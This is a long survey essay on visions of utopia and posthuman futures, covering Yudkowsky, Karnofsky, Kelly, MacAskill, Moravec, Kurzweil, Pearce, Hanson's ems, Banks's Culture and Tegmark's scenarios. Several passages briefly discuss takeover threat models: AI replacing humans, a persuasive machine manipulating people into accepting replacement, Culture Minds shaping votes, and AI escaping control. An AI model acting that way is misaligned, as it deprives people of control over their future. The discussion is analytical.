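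Making a video game easier does not always make it better, and Yudkowsky thinks the same is true of life. A good future would replace drudgery with better challenges rather than remove all effort. It would also need novelty, in an amount that depends on how fast a person learns. A child enjoys tic-tac-toe until she sees how to avoid losing, and a brighter child sees it sooner. More intelligent people therefore tire of a given game sooner, but they can also take on harder ones. Yudkowsky wants people to grow more intelligent slowly enough to absorb each change.

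Yudkowsky also thinks that most people would dislike living in the shadow of far superior minds, and that nobody should be a pawn of more powerful beings. This is a problem for Bostrom's artificial purpose, which relies on an AI to design people's challenges. Yudkowsky says that offering people a way around a challenge makes it feel less real, even if they don't take it. Many hikers happily walk up mountains that have cable cars, which is some evidence against this. But a helpful superintelligence could offer to carry the hiker at every step, which a cable car can't do.

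Yudkowsky's rule that each person's life should keep getting better seems to exclude a final state. The rule is compatible with an upper limit on how good life can be, because gains of a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on can continue forever without adding up to more than one. But the tenth gain would be only about a thousandth, and soon nobody would notice any improvement. Either life has no practical upper limit or people will eventually have to be content with variety instead of progress.

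His solution to the problem of powerful beings suggests that a utopia's rules could be final even if life under them keeps changing. He proposes a world with stable rules, the same for everyone, that is good because the rules were chosen well at the start rather than because someone constantly interferes in people's lives. Chess players have used the same basic rules for centuries without running out of new games. Bostrom similarly compares life after progress has ended to a kaleidoscope that keeps producing new patterns under fixed rules. This version of step 5 is much more plausible than one in which nothing changes, but it still requires the founders to choose rules that suit everyone who will ever live under them, including descendants who may have redesigned themselves.

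In *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky adds that a much better world would frighten us. Benjamin Franklin would probably agree that life has improved since the eighteenth century, but much about the present would still disgust or alarm him. As an exercise, Yudkowsky invented a better world that offended his own beliefs. People there have got rid of science textbooks, and discussing science in public is as rude as giving away the end of a film, because it deprives others of the joy of discovery. He eventually began to find the idea attractive.

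He warns that a shocking future isn't necessarily a good one, since most shocking changes are for the worse. If 90% of good futures and 99% of bad ones would frighten us, being frightened should lower our estimate of the chance that a future is good only slightly, from 50% to about 48%. A reader of *31 Laws of Fun* raised a harder problem, which is that Franklin might be horrified by some things today because they really are horrifying, and people who grew up with them may be badly placed to judge.

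### Why descriptions of utopia repel people

In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, describes trying to find a utopia that most people would like. He collected descriptions from books, wrote some of his own, and asked several hundred people to rate them from 1 to 5. No description averaged 4 or higher. He also went to the annual conference of the Society for Utopian Studies, where most attendees were literary scholars and much of the discussion was about dystopias.

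He thinks utopias tend to sound dull, homogeneous and alien. They sound dull because they lack conflict, which is an important part of humour and friendship as well as stories. They sound homogeneous because an author can describe only a few ways of life in detail, and a way of life that suits some people looks like tyranny when everybody has to follow it. They sound alien because we value many things about our present lives that we could not easily list, so an invented world always seems to have something missing.

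His main example is *Walden Two*, a novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner about a community whose members work about four hours a day and spend the rest of their time on art, sport and games. Almost every detail sounds like an improvement, yet Karnofsky cannot help imagining fake smiles and a vague pressure not to complain. The community also raises its children in common and forbids people to thank one another, which reminds him of Aldous Huxley's dystopia *Brave New World*.

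A writer can avoid these problems by being vague. The highest-rated description in the survey said mainly that people could do whatever they liked as long as they didn't interfere with others, and that everyone was wealthy and had good friends. But Karnofsky finds such worlds uninspiring because they are too hard to picture. Carlsmith (2021), in *Actually possible*, describes a similar choice between "concrete" utopias, which resemble a slightly improved present and fall short of what is possible, and "sublime" ones, which are so far beyond us that they lose their emotional appeal. Carlsmith suggests starting from the best moments of our lives and imagining how much further in the same direction life could go.

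People agree much more about single improvements than about whole worlds. *Visualizing Utopia* reports that in the same survey, "no one goes hungry" and "there is no violent conflict" both scored at least 4.5. Karnofsky therefore starts with a world exactly like ours but without cancer, and moves by stages to one in which everyone feels constant pleasure. His favourite is a waiting room with four doors, each leading to a different kind of utopia. People choose a door and a way of reconsidering the choice. For example, they might forget the waiting room completely but find themselves back in it after ten years. Anyone can design a new world and add a door to it.

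These essays weaken the popular argument that no good world is possible because all the known descriptions of one sound unpleasant. If every good world would sound unpleasant in a short description, the way those descriptions sound is poor evidence that utopia is impossible, though it is not evidence that utopia is possible either. In a passage that Karnofsky quotes in *Utopia links*, the economist Robin Hanson suggests another reason for people's lack of interest. People say that they want peace and fairness for everyone, but they also want to rise above others, and a utopia offers few fights to win. If he is right, better descriptions would not make utopia much more appealing, and real utopias would need plenty of harmless ways to compete.

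Karnofsky thinks people will improve the world gradually, through many separate decisions, rather than by choosing a perfect world outright. He expects the result to be better than anyone could now describe. Max More, Kevin Kelly and MacAskill have each proposed a way to make progress without a fixed destination. People following any of these proposals need some other way to tell whether things are going wrong, because they have no picture of an ideal world to compare their own with.

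### Perpetual progress

Critics often accuse transhumanists of wanting a perfect world. In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, More (2013) replies that this confuses continual improvement, which involves endless change, with a final, static state of perfection. Answering a similar complaint on a mailing list, More (2000) wrote that perpetual progress is a process and not a journey to "some final endpoint". He uses the word "extropia" for a society whose goals keep moving further away as people approach them.

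People cannot measure their progress by the distance to a goal that keeps moving. They have to judge each change by the standards they hold at the time, and those standards may change too. For example, a community could edit its members' minds to make grief a little milder in each generation. Every generation would approve of the latest change, but after twenty generations nobody would much mind when a friend died. No one alive by then would see a problem, even though the founders would have been appalled.

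The open society described in *Principles of Extropy* (More 2003) offers some protection against this. It lets people criticise everything, changes its institutions one at a time, and allows anyone to leave a group whose rules they dislike. If many people leave, or if leaders start to punish critics, something has probably gone wrong. In the example, a neighbouring community that had kept its grief could point out what the first community had lost. But these signals come only from those who can speak and leave, so they would not come from animals or from digital minds that the law treated as property.

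Progress also might not be "perpetual". If control over nature has a maximum, technological progress must slow and stop, whatever people want. More's principles also cover wisdom and character, which might keep improving for longer, but nobody knows whether they have a limit.

### Protopia

Kelly coined the word "protopia" in 2011 for a future that is only slightly better than the present. In The Technium's *Protopia*, he wrote that he had never met a utopia he would want to live in. He later argued more fully that a world without problems would stagnate, because problems drive people to improve things. In his account, every invention solves one problem and creates others, as ships brought shipwrecks and cheap food brought obesity. People still gain, because each invention leaves them with a few more choices, such as occupations that did not exist three hundred years ago.

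Kelly expects the world to improve by 1% or 2% a year. At 1%, it would be about 2.7 times better after a century and about 20 times better after three. This growth could not continue indefinitely if it required a matching increase in resources. At 1% a year, resource use would grow by a factor of 10²² in about 5,100 years, and 10²² is roughly the number of stars humanity could ever reach.

Kelly wants people to steer by continually measuring the benefits and harms of what they have made and inventing remedies for the harms. He admits that a difference of 1% is almost invisible except in retrospect. If wars, harvests and other accidents make the yearly change vary randomly by about 5 percentage points either way, the uncertainty in the average change after n years is 5/√n points. An average gain of 1 point is therefore twice as large as the uncertainty only after 100 years. A protopia could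 stand still for most of a century before anyone could be reasonably sure that it had. Particular harms, such as a poisonous additive in food, are much easier to detect, so Kelly's method works best for problems that somebody has thought of measuring.

Kelly also accepts that protopia fails if a catastrophe interrupts the steady growth, so people would have to prevent disasters that they cannot learn from by trial and error.

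### Viatopia

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said that he had "no clue" what a good society containing both humans and trillions of AI beings would look like. His essay *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) proposes aiming instead for a society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. Similarly, lost travellers can know that reaching higher ground would help even if they don't know where they should end up.

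MacAskill rejects utopianism because every generation has been confident about its ideal society and has looked badly mistaken to its descendants. He also thinks that solving urgent problems one by one, as Kelly suggests, won't be enough when superintelligence arrives, because many enormous problems will come at once and people will need a way to choose between them. For example, they could speed up AI to cure diseases sooner, or slow it down to gain time for wiser decisions. Someone who looks only at the most urgent problem might take the quick benefit and lose a much better future.

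His provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes things useful for almost any goal, such as wealth, scientific knowledge, a very low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. It also includes conditions for steering well: people are willing to reflect on their values, better arguments win over time, and a wide variety of futures remains possible.

Viatopia has the clearest warning signs of the three proposals, because people can check many of its conditions without knowing the destination. If one company gained control of every army, or a government made it impossible to repeal its laws, society would have fewer options left, and people could see this happening within years rather than generations. Other conditions, such as whether better arguments are winning, are harder to check, because somebody has to judge which arguments are better, and a society that had gone wrong would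 probably judge badly.

Two items on the list can also conflict. MacAskill wants many futures to remain open, but also enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the institutions of viatopia. If those institutions have a serious fault, the same stability will make it harder to correct. Brobin reports that MacAskill suggests making more agreements explicitly temporary, which would help. When a treaty expires after thirty years, people have to ask whether it still works, even if nobody has complained.

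A viatopia is meant to be temporary, because a society that refused to close off any option would never reach a near-best future. Sooner or later it would have to take an irreversible step, such as sending out the first ships to settle other galaxies. It would have to base this step on its own reflection, since it would have no finished picture of the ideal to check the decision against. If that reflection had gone wrong without anyone noticing, the mistake would spread to the new settlements.

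## How futurists picture the posthuman world

Most people who write about the far future are more specific about the destination than MacAskill recommends, describing who will live in the posthuman world, who will run it and sometimes how it will collect taxes. Five questions make their accounts easier to compare: who lives there, what they are made of, who holds power, what the inhabitants value, and whether history comes to an end.

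### Three kinds of posthuman future

*"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales* (Taillandier, 2021) identifies three kinds of posthuman future in mainly American transhumanist writing from the 1960s onwards: Promethean, spontaneous and scalar. Each draws on a different liberal idea of who or what makes history.

In a Promethean future, individuals remake themselves. Cryonics, Ettinger's proposal to freeze the dead, is an example. A woman who arranges to have her body frozen rejects the usual limit on her life, and she doesn't need the rest of society to change with her. The value behind this kind of future is unlimited personal liberty.

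A spontaneous future grows out of many separate choices, without a plan, much as market prices combine knowledge that no single person has. One example involves nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom. If cheap machines could make almost anything, millions of people could try out new ways of living at once, and others could copy whatever worked.

A scalar future is about scale, and it requires somebody to add up the interests of everyone who may ever live and act on the total. Superintelligence fits such a future because one machine could affect all those people. Moorhouse and MacAskill reason similarly when they compare futures that fill different numbers of galaxies.

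Taillandier says the three ideas partly conflict. Suppose a man wants to make a million copies of his mind. On the Promethean view, that is his own business. On the spontaneous view, it depends on whether he can pay for them. On the scalar view, it depends on whether someone else could make better use of the resources.

### Machine descendants

The roboticist Hans Moravec expected intelligent machines to support humans through a long retirement and then outgrow them. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), he predicted four generations of general-purpose robots, each with about thirty times the computing power of the one before. The first would have the brainpower of a reptile and the fourth, in the 2030s, that of a human. He was too optimistic about the early part of this timetable, expecting robots that could cook gourmet meals, tune up cars and weed lawns by 2010.

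Moravec expected that as robots took over production, their owners would grow rich while everyone else ran out of money to buy what the robots made. Voters would solve this by taxing the robot companies and paying everybody a pension, gradually lowering the retirement age "towards birth". Humans would stay in charge because only they could vote. Moravec had few qualms about keeping superior minds in bondage, since engineers could build a robot to enjoy its role. Engineers would also build the law into each company's motives, including a duty to join other companies in suppressing outlaws.

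In Moravec's scenario, people could improve their bodies and minds within broad human limits. Anyone who wanted to go further would have to give up their pension, their vote and the right to live on Earth, in return for enough money to set up home in space. There they would join machines left behind by failed companies, and Moravec calls both groups "Exes". Exes would redesign themselves freely, and any that fell behind its neighbours would be "likely to be eaten".

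Moravec thinks most Exes would still behave decently, because a good reputation would be valuable to beings that live for a very long time and remember billions of others. But Fox and Shulman's point about cooperation applies here too, because retired humans would have very little to offer in return. Moravec himself acknowledged the danger in an article excerpted by Elon University, where he describes a bankrupt company's abandoned research station turning into "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife" that could plunder the materials around it.

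His remedy is for law-abiding companies to defend the planet, but he expects the Exes, the machines in space, to develop faster than those on Earth because they face fewer restrictions and more competition. If the Exes doubled their abilities every year and the defenders every two years, the Exes would be about a thousand times ahead after twenty years (2²⁰ against 2¹⁰), and the retirement would last only as long as they allowed it to.

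Moravec speculates that humans may end up like pets or animals in a nature preserve, but he does not seem to mind, and he regards the machines as "children of our minds" (The Futurist, *Robots*, 1999).

### Humans merged with machines

The inventor Ray Kurzweil thinks people and machines will become the same thing. The Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, divides the history of the universe into stages according to where information is stored. Information is stored first in atoms, then in DNA, brains and technology. In the fifth epoch, human intelligence merges with technology, and in the sixth, intelligence spreads until "the universe wakes up". Kurzweil calls the coming change "neither utopian nor dystopian", although he expects people to live for as long as they want.

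In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, a summary of his 2024 book, Kurzweil predicts that in the late 2030s, robots the size of red blood cells will enter the brain through its capillaries and connect its top layer to artificial neurons in the cloud. By 2045, this would make people a million times more intelligent. They would also stop ageing. Kurzweil estimates that for each year people who look after their health live, medical progress already gives them back about four months of life expectancy. He expects this to reach a full year by the mid-2030s.

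The engineering is vague. A talk covered by MIT SHASS's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* describes the robots as "the size of molecules", roughly a thousand times smaller than blood cells. Kurzweil's record on dates is mixed. In 2003 he said that drugs letting people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight would be available in five to ten years. They were not, and today's successful weight-loss drugs work mostly by making people want less food. On AI he has done much better. In 1999 he predicted human-level AI by 2029, and by his account 80% of the experts at a Stanford conference on the prediction thought it would take at least a century.

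Even if the merger worked, the human might not survive it in any important sense. If the merged mind were a million times larger than a brain, the biological part would be a tiny fraction of it. That part could still matter if the rest of the mind grew out of the person's memories and kept caring about the same things. But the artificial part would need computers, and whoever ran them could switch off 99.9999% of the person. Kurzweil writes much more about what people could do after the merger than about who would have power over them.

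### A world without suffering

David Pearce, who founded the World Transhumanist Association with Bostrom, thinks people could gain eternal youth, unlimited wealth and superintelligence and be no happier. In *The Abolitionist Project* (HedWeb, 2007), the text of a talk, he argues that everyone has a partly inherited level of wellbeing to which they tend to return after good and bad events, and that these gains would not change it. Without a change in the biology of mood, he sees no evidence that people would be much happier on average than hunter-gatherers were.

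Pearce considers three ways to change it. The first, "wireheading", means stimulating the brain's pleasure centres with electrodes. It feels just as good after two days as after two minutes, but wireheads would stop responding to the world and would not want to raise children, so other people would soon outnumber them. Drugs could work if chemists found much better ones, but everybody would have to take them from birth. Pearce prefers genetic engineering. A few people, whom psychiatrists call hyperthymic, are naturally very happy yet still energetic and responsive to events. He would like everyone to be born that way, and eventually to be far happier than any hyperthymic person is today.

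People would still need something like pain to warn them of danger. Pearce argues that a change in feeling could serve as the warning even if it never became unpleasant. He suggests in an interview with Raal (2025), in *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness*, that if human feelings now run from −10 to +10, engineered ones could run from +70 to +100. Touching a hot stove might then take someone from +95 down to +71. Nobody has tested whether a person who still felt wonderful at +71 would pull their hand away fast enough.

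Pearce expects the change to happen because parents will soon choose their children's genes and will want happy children. Many parents might choose happiness, but others might choose ambition or a talent for exams. Parental choice would also not help wild animals, whose suffering Pearce wants to end too.

Pearce's argument is a good objection to the view that intelligence and wealth alone would make people happy. It is weaker against a superintelligence that aims to make them happy, because such a machine could design the genetic changes. Pearce himself hopes for what he calls full-spectrum superintelligence, in which living people rewrite their own genes and add implants until they can do everything their machines can. He does not want a digital machine to be humanity's successor, and he believes that ordinary digital computers will never be conscious because they cannot combine many separate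 signals into a unified experience.

### Copied minds

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) asked what would happen if people learned to copy brains into computers before they could build human-level AI from scratch. A scanner would record each small unit of a brain, such as a synapse, and its connections. A computer would then run a model of all these units together, which would behave like the original person. The engineers would not need to understand how the brain thinks, just as a programmer can move software to a new computer without understanding everything it does.

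Such a mind would be easy to copy, and Hanson argues that copying would drive down wages. Suppose human contract lawyers earn $100 an hour, and an uploaded lawyer can rent her hardware for $2 an hour. If she thinks life is worth living on $3 an hour, she will agree to more copies of herself as long as the wage is higher than that. Her copies will compete with one another until the wage falls to $3. Other uploaded lawyers may find this appalling and refuse to copy themselves, but the wage will still fall and they will lose their jobs to her copies.

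Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, develops this into a society of "ems", short for emulations. Most wages would go to copies of the thousand most productive humans. The copies of each person would form a clan whose members trusted one another more than families do now. Ems would work perhaps 12 hours a day and earn little more than it cost to run them, but they would never have to feel hunger or physical pain. An em would often start the day by making a copy to do a short job. The copy would end when the job did, and ems would think of this as forgetting an afternoon rather than dying.

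Hanson expects the era to last only a year or two by the calendar, with an economy that doubles in less than a month. At one doubling a month, the economy would grow about 17-million-fold (2²⁴) in two years. A typical em would run at a thousand times human speed, so those two years would feel to it like two thousand. Humans would live comfortably at the edges of this world, too slow to take much part in it.

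Hanson offers this as a forecast, not an ideal, though he thinks most ems would find it good to be an em. Bryan Caplan, another economist, doubts many of the details. On Econlib (2016), he points out that Hanson often bases his predictions about ems on how people in general behave, even though employers would copy only a tiny selection of people. Caplan thinks employers would probably choose humble workaholics with hardly any personal life, so ems would be much less like us than Hanson supposes.

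A bigger problem is Hanson's assumption that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived. As of December 2026, nobody has emulated a human brain, but other kinds of AI already do a great deal of skilled work. The argument about wages doesn't depend on emulating brains, though, because developers can copy these systems too. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* considers what would happen to human wages if people competed with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do what people can. Better technology might keep wages up for a while, but in the long run labour would be abundant while land and energy stayed scarce, so wages could fall below what a person needs to live. In Hanson's scenario, humans avoid this only if they have income other than wages.

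### The Culture

The novelist Iain M. Banks created the Culture, the best-known fictional world in which machines far cleverer than people look after them. *A few notes on The Culture* describes a civilisation of about thirty trillion people that has existed for some nine thousand years. Most live on enormous artificial rings in space. The most capable machines, called Minds, run the rings and the starships. On a ship, humans have a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites".

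Nobody in Banks's Culture has to work or pay for anything. Machines too simple to be conscious do the factory work, so the Culture does not exploit its machines either. People can switch off pain, produce drugs in their own glands and change sex over about a year. Banks gives these abilities a political use. If life were better for one sex, more and more people would change to it, and everyone would see that something was wrong. If most people spent their lives drugged, it would be a sign that ordinary life had become too dull. A well-meaning machine would need signals like these to find problems that nobody complains about.

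The Culture has no laws. Anyone can call a vote on anything, and everyone affected can take part, including the machines. A murderer is offered treatment and gets a "slap-drone", a small robot that follows them for life to make sure they never kill again. The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* quotes the novels' explanation that the real penalty is "social death", as murderers stop getting invited to parties.

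The votes may matter less than they seem to. A Mind usually carries out the decision, and it could presumably predict how people would vote and influence what they heard beforehand. The humans cannot force a Mind to obey them, so their freedom depends on the Minds wanting them to be free. The Culture therefore illustrates the hopeful argument with its third step assumed.

Banks gives two reasons for granting it. First, he thinks any real AI would consider a machine that turned the universe into copies of itself mad and, worse, boring. But if the orthogonality thesis is right, a highly intelligent AI could want exactly that. His second reason is that earlier AIs designed the Culture's AIs to be curious, within broad limits. This is a much better reason, and it makes their good behaviour a result of design.

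Humans in the Culture usually live for 350 to 400 years and then choose to die, because they feel that death gives life a shape. They also need to feel useful, which is the problem Bostrom discusses in *Deep Utopia*. Most of them meet this need indirectly, through the Culture's efforts to help less fortunate civilisations. The Culture would need another source of pride if those efforts ever succeeded completely.

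### Tegmark's twelve outcomes

*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises twelve possible futures that the physicist Max Tegmark describes in his book *Life 3.0*. In some, humans live alongside advanced AI. In others, AI replaces humans. In the rest, something prevents superintelligence or stops it from spreading.

| Group | Outcome | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | Libertarian utopia | Property rights keep the peace between humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences |
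| Coexistence | Benevolent dictator | An AI runs society under strict rules, and most people are glad of it |
| Coexistence | Egalitarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs and uploads live without property, on a guaranteed income |
| Coexistence | Protector god | A hidden AI makes people happier while letting them feel in control |
| Coexistence | Enslaved god | Humans confine a superintelligence and use what it produces, for good or ill |
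| Coexistence | Zookeeper | An AI keeps some humans, who feel like animals in a zoo |
| Replacement | Conquerors | AI gets rid of humans by a method they do not understand |
| Replacement | Descendants | AI replaces humans gently, and they are proud of it |
| Prevention | Gatekeeper | One superintelligence stops anyone from building another and otherwise interferes very little |
| Prevention | 1984 | A human surveillance state bans the research |
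| Prevention | Reversion | People return to simple technology, like the Amish |
| Prevention | Self-destruction | Humanity destroys itself before it builds a superintelligence |

Only two of the twelve scenarios, the benevolent dictator and the protector god, clearly require a superintelligence that cares about people. The libertarian utopia needs superintelligences that respect property, which they might do from self-interest while humans still had some power. The enslaved god only has to stay confined, and the gatekeeper to keep to its narrow task. The egalitarian utopia, at least in Conn's summary, includes no superintelligence.

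The descendants scenario is harder to classify. It ends like the conquerors scenario, with machines and no humans, but the last humans feel differently about it. A considerate machine might give them good reasons to be proud, but a ruthless and persuasive one could make them just as proud for bad reasons, because people who did not resist would be easier to replace.

Tegmark (2017), *Superintelligence survey*, let readers say which outcome they preferred. Tegmark argued that people should decide what future they want and try to create it, instead of asking what will happen as if the answer were fixed. This assumes that they still have a choice. In the spontaneous kind of future, or in Hanson's, they might all prefer something else and still get the same result.

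### What company leaders promise

The people who run AI companies write about a nearer future, in which most people are still recognisably human. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, imagines millions of copies of an AI cleverer than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thinks it could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, ending most cancers and infectious diseases and perhaps doubling the human lifespan. Like Kelly, he does not expect intelligence to bring instant results, because experiments take time and institutions change slowly.

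Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to get ahead in AI and then share the benefits with countries that join it. He is much less sure how people would earn a living once machines did everything better, and he thinks a universal basic income would be only a small part of the answer. He says that the Culture's principles are similar to his own.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) that the takeoff had already started but would feel gradual to those living through it. He expects that people in the 2030s will still love their families, play games and swim in lakes, while intelligence and energy become hugely abundant. He proposes first making sure that AI does what people really want in the long term, then making superintelligence cheap and widely available so that no person, company or country controls too much of it.

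Mark Zuckerberg of Meta published *Personal Superintelligence* a month later. He wants each person to have a superintelligence that helps with their own goals, and contrasts this with a plan to automate all valuable work and let humanity live on a dole. Moravec had proposed nearly the same arrangement, which he saw as a comfortable retirement.

All three men sell AI and have a commercial reason to make the future sound wonderful and familiar. Amodei has also written at length about the dangers in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), including AI systems that escape human control and people who use AI to build weapons or seize power. The hopeful essays mostly describe what happens if such problems are solved, so they are poor evidence that good outcomes are likely. They also cover little beyond the first decades. If AI doubled the human lifespan, many people alive today would live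 into the 22nd century, and by then some of them might want the changes that Kurzweil and Moravec describe.

### One author's ideal, another's disaster

| Picture | Who lives there | What they are made of | Who holds power | What they value | Does history end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine descendants | Retired humans on Earth, Exes in space | Flesh on Earth, machinery in space | Human voters on Earth, nobody in space | Comfort on Earth, growth and survival in space | No, evolution goes on |
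| Merger | Humans joined to AI | Some brain tissue, but mostly computers | Hardly discussed | Intelligence, creativity, long life | Perhaps, once intelligence fills the universe |
| World without suffering | Our descendants and other animals | Redesigned flesh, with implants | Mainly parents, who choose genes | Bliss, and an end to suffering | Suffering ends, but exploration goes on |
| Copied minds | Ems, with humans at the edges | Computer hardware | The most productive clans | Work and loyalty | No, a new era follows within a year or two |
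| The Culture | Humans, drones and Minds | Altered flesh and machinery | Minds, guided by votes | Pleasure, curiosity, usefulness | Nearly, in a steady state lasting thousands of generations |
| Company leaders | Humans with AI helpers | Mostly ordinary flesh | Democracies or individuals, depending on the author | Health, wealth, freedom | No |

The most important disagreement is about what minds can be made of. If Pearce is right that digital computers cannot be conscious, Hanson's world has an enormous economy and almost nobody to enjoy it. Anyone whose brain was destroyed in the scanning would have died, and Pearce calls uploading everyone in this way "a holocaust option". If Pearce is wrong, ems have lives that matter as much as ours, and switching one off after an hour's work may be seriously wrong. Asking the ems would not settle the question because, as Hanson noted, an upload acts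 like the original person and so must act as if it feels.

Banks and Hanson disagree about competition. Banks considers the market "a crude and essentially blind system" and thinks intelligent beings can plan something better. Hanson thinks competition will eventually make minds poor and hard-working again, whatever they would prefer. Moravec gives a reason to side with Hanson. He argues that even superintelligences will foresee the future only dimly, especially when it depends on other superintelligences, so selection will decide which of their plans survive. The limits on prediction make this plausible. But to restrain competition, a society only has to notice when somebody starts copying themselves without limit and be able to stop them, which doesn't require foreseeing everything.

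That takes a lot of power. Hanson thinks global limits on copying would require strong surveillance. The Culture sends machines after anyone who leaves to make themselves emperor of a backward planet, though it has no surveillance state. Pearce's world might need something similar, because a less happy kind of mind that was even slightly more productive would spread unless someone protected happiness.

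These writers also differ widely on how much of the universe they want to use. By Banks's figures, the mass of one Earth would make 1,500 complete rings with room for 50 billion people each, or 75 trillion people. That is more than twice the Culture's population, and the Culture leaves nearly everything else wild. In Kurzweil's last epoch, intelligence saturates all the matter and energy in the universe. Banks asks "where is the fun in that?" of those who want to spread everywhere, but someone who accepts the total view would regard the Culture as wasting almost all of a galaxy.

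Some of these conflicts would matter less if people could live in separate worlds, as they can in Karnofsky's waiting room with four doors. People could choose to enlarge their minds, or to live four good centuries and then die. Other conflicts would remain. Pearce is a negative utilitarian, which for him means that no amount of happiness can justify the suffering of even one child. He told Raal that he would press a hypothetical off-switch for all suffering, although in practice he wants the law to protect life. He could not be content with a painless world while people suffered in another. And a civilisation that meant to use all the matter in the universe would eventually need the matter in the other worlds.

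## Heaven and salvation in posthuman thought

Several of these futures include things that religions promised first, such as an end to death, better bodies and reunion with the dead. Some critics conclude that the forecasts are superstition presented as science, while some believers conclude that religion was right. To judge either conclusion, we need to know where the resemblance comes from and how close it is.

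### Apocalyptic AI

The religion scholar Robert Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, identified three features of early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. Believers felt out of place in a corrupt world, longed for a heavenly one to replace it, and expected to receive purified bodies so that they could live there. He found the same features in popular books about robotics and AI, above all those of Moravec and Kurzweil.

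*The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) compares the robotics books with religious texts such as the Book of Revelation. In the religious texts, good people suffer under evil forces until God defeats those forces and founds a new kingdom. In the robotics books, the enemy is the body, which learns slowly, forgets quickly and dies. The upheaval comes when machines overtake people, and paradise is a virtual world where people live on as software and computers "resurrect" the dead by simulating them. The ancient writers were certain the new kingdom would come because they believed God had planned it. Moravec and Kurzweil are nearly as certain of their future because they think evolution and the growth of computing make it inevitable.

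Posthuman accounts of salvation leave out a major part of the religious story, the Last Judgment. In Jewish and Christian tradition, salvation depends on how a person has lived. Krüger (2024), in *The future never dies*, points out that writers on posthuman futures offer immortality to everyone alive. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, suspects that only people who could afford the technology would be saved.

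Geraci thinks religion helps to explain why Western authors picture the future this way, and compares the West with Japan. In Shinto, spiritual power can be present in rocks, trees and manufactured things. Shinto priests often performed rituals when Japanese factories introduced their first robots, and in 1928 some people prayed to a golden automaton that Makoto Nishimura had made for the new emperor's celebrations. In Geraci's view, these traditions help people to welcome robots into ordinary life, without hoping to escape into a machine. The comparison is suggestive, but it cannot show that religion caused the difference, because Japan and the United States differ in many other ways.

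Geraci also argues that these ideas have effects whether or not they are true. Kurzweil spoke to the US Congress in favour of a nanotechnology bill that became law in 2003, and the final text included concerns about cyborgs and hyperintelligent machines.

### From Dante to the Omega Point

The oldest link between heaven and transhumanism is the verb *trasumanar*, "to pass beyond the human". Dante uses it in the first canto of *Paradiso* for the change he undergoes as he rises towards heaven, which he says words cannot express. Delport (2023), in *The artifice of eternity*, explains that Dante is alluding to Glaucus, a character in Ovid who eats a magical herb and becomes a sea god. In Dante's case, divine grace causes the change through his guide, Beatrice. O'Gieblyn (2017), in *God in the Machine*, traces the English word "transhuman" to an 1814 translation of this passage.

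This link is weak, because a word can stay in use after its original meaning is lost. Nikolai Fedorov, a Russian Orthodox ascetic of the late nineteenth century, provides a much stronger one, because he combined a religious goal with a technological method decades before anyone built a computer. He learned from Darwin that humans had evolved, and argued that they could now direct their own evolution and use science to raise the dead. The resurrection that the Bible promised would be "a task not of miracle but of knowledge and common labour".

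The French Jesuit and paleontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin expected evolution to end in what he called the Omega Point. In 1949 he proposed that a worldwide network of machines would let human minds merge, after which humanity would break out of space and time and unite with God. He believed Christ was guiding the whole process. According to Delport, some scholars doubt that Teilhard was a forerunner of transhumanism, because he wanted technology to deepen people's spiritual union and was not trying to use it to abolish death.

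Teilhard's friend Julian Huxley took up many of the same ideas without the religion, and in a 1951 lecture suggested "transhumanism" as a name for them. Their friendship makes influence likely. The evidence that Teilhard influenced Kurzweil is less direct. Krüger notes that Kurzweil's history of the universe, like Teilhard's, runs from matter to life to mind and ends with a universal intelligence, but that Kurzweil does not say where he got the scheme. The similar ending is the better evidence of borrowing, because almost anyone who divided cosmic history into stages would start with matter, life and mind.

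Krüger is equally sceptical about the secular origins that transhumanists claim for their ideas. Transhumanists such as Bostrom have named critics of religion, including the French philosopher Condorcet, as forerunners, but Krüger finds no concrete evidence for the connection. The idea of progress was also never purely secular. In eighteenth-century Britain, thinkers such as the chemist and minister Joseph Priestley regarded scientific progress as God's plan, which humans had a duty to carry out. Krüger therefore sees a long-running contest between secular, traditional religious and mixed views of the future, in which each side defines itself partly by rejecting the others. If he is right, it is a mistake to ask whether hopes for a posthuman future are science or religion, because the two were already mixed when these hopes began.

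### Tipler's collapsing universe

In *The Physics of Immortality*, the physicist Frank Tipler turned the Omega Point into a prediction that astronomers could check. He told the science writer John Horgan, in *Is the Omega Point Ironic Science?*, that the theory grew out of a 1979 paper by Freeman Dyson on how life might survive forever in a universe that never stops expanding. Tipler wondered whether life could do the same in a universe that stops expanding and collapses.

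A collapsing universe has only a limited time left, but it might still have room for an unlimited number of thoughts. If the first thought takes half a second and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many thoughts fit into a single second. Tipler argued that the collapse would provide enough energy for computers to speed up in this way, so the minds inside them would experience an endless life before the universe ended. The computers' memory would also grow without limit, and eventually they could simulate everyone who had ever lived. If no record of someone survived, they could simulate every possible human being, which would be certain to include that person, along with countless people who had never existed.

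As Internet Infidels explains in a review, Tipler's theory requires the universe to be finite and end in a single point, and life to spread throughout it. Tipler realised that life could spread this far only if there were no event horizons, which are boundaries that no signal can cross from one side to the other.

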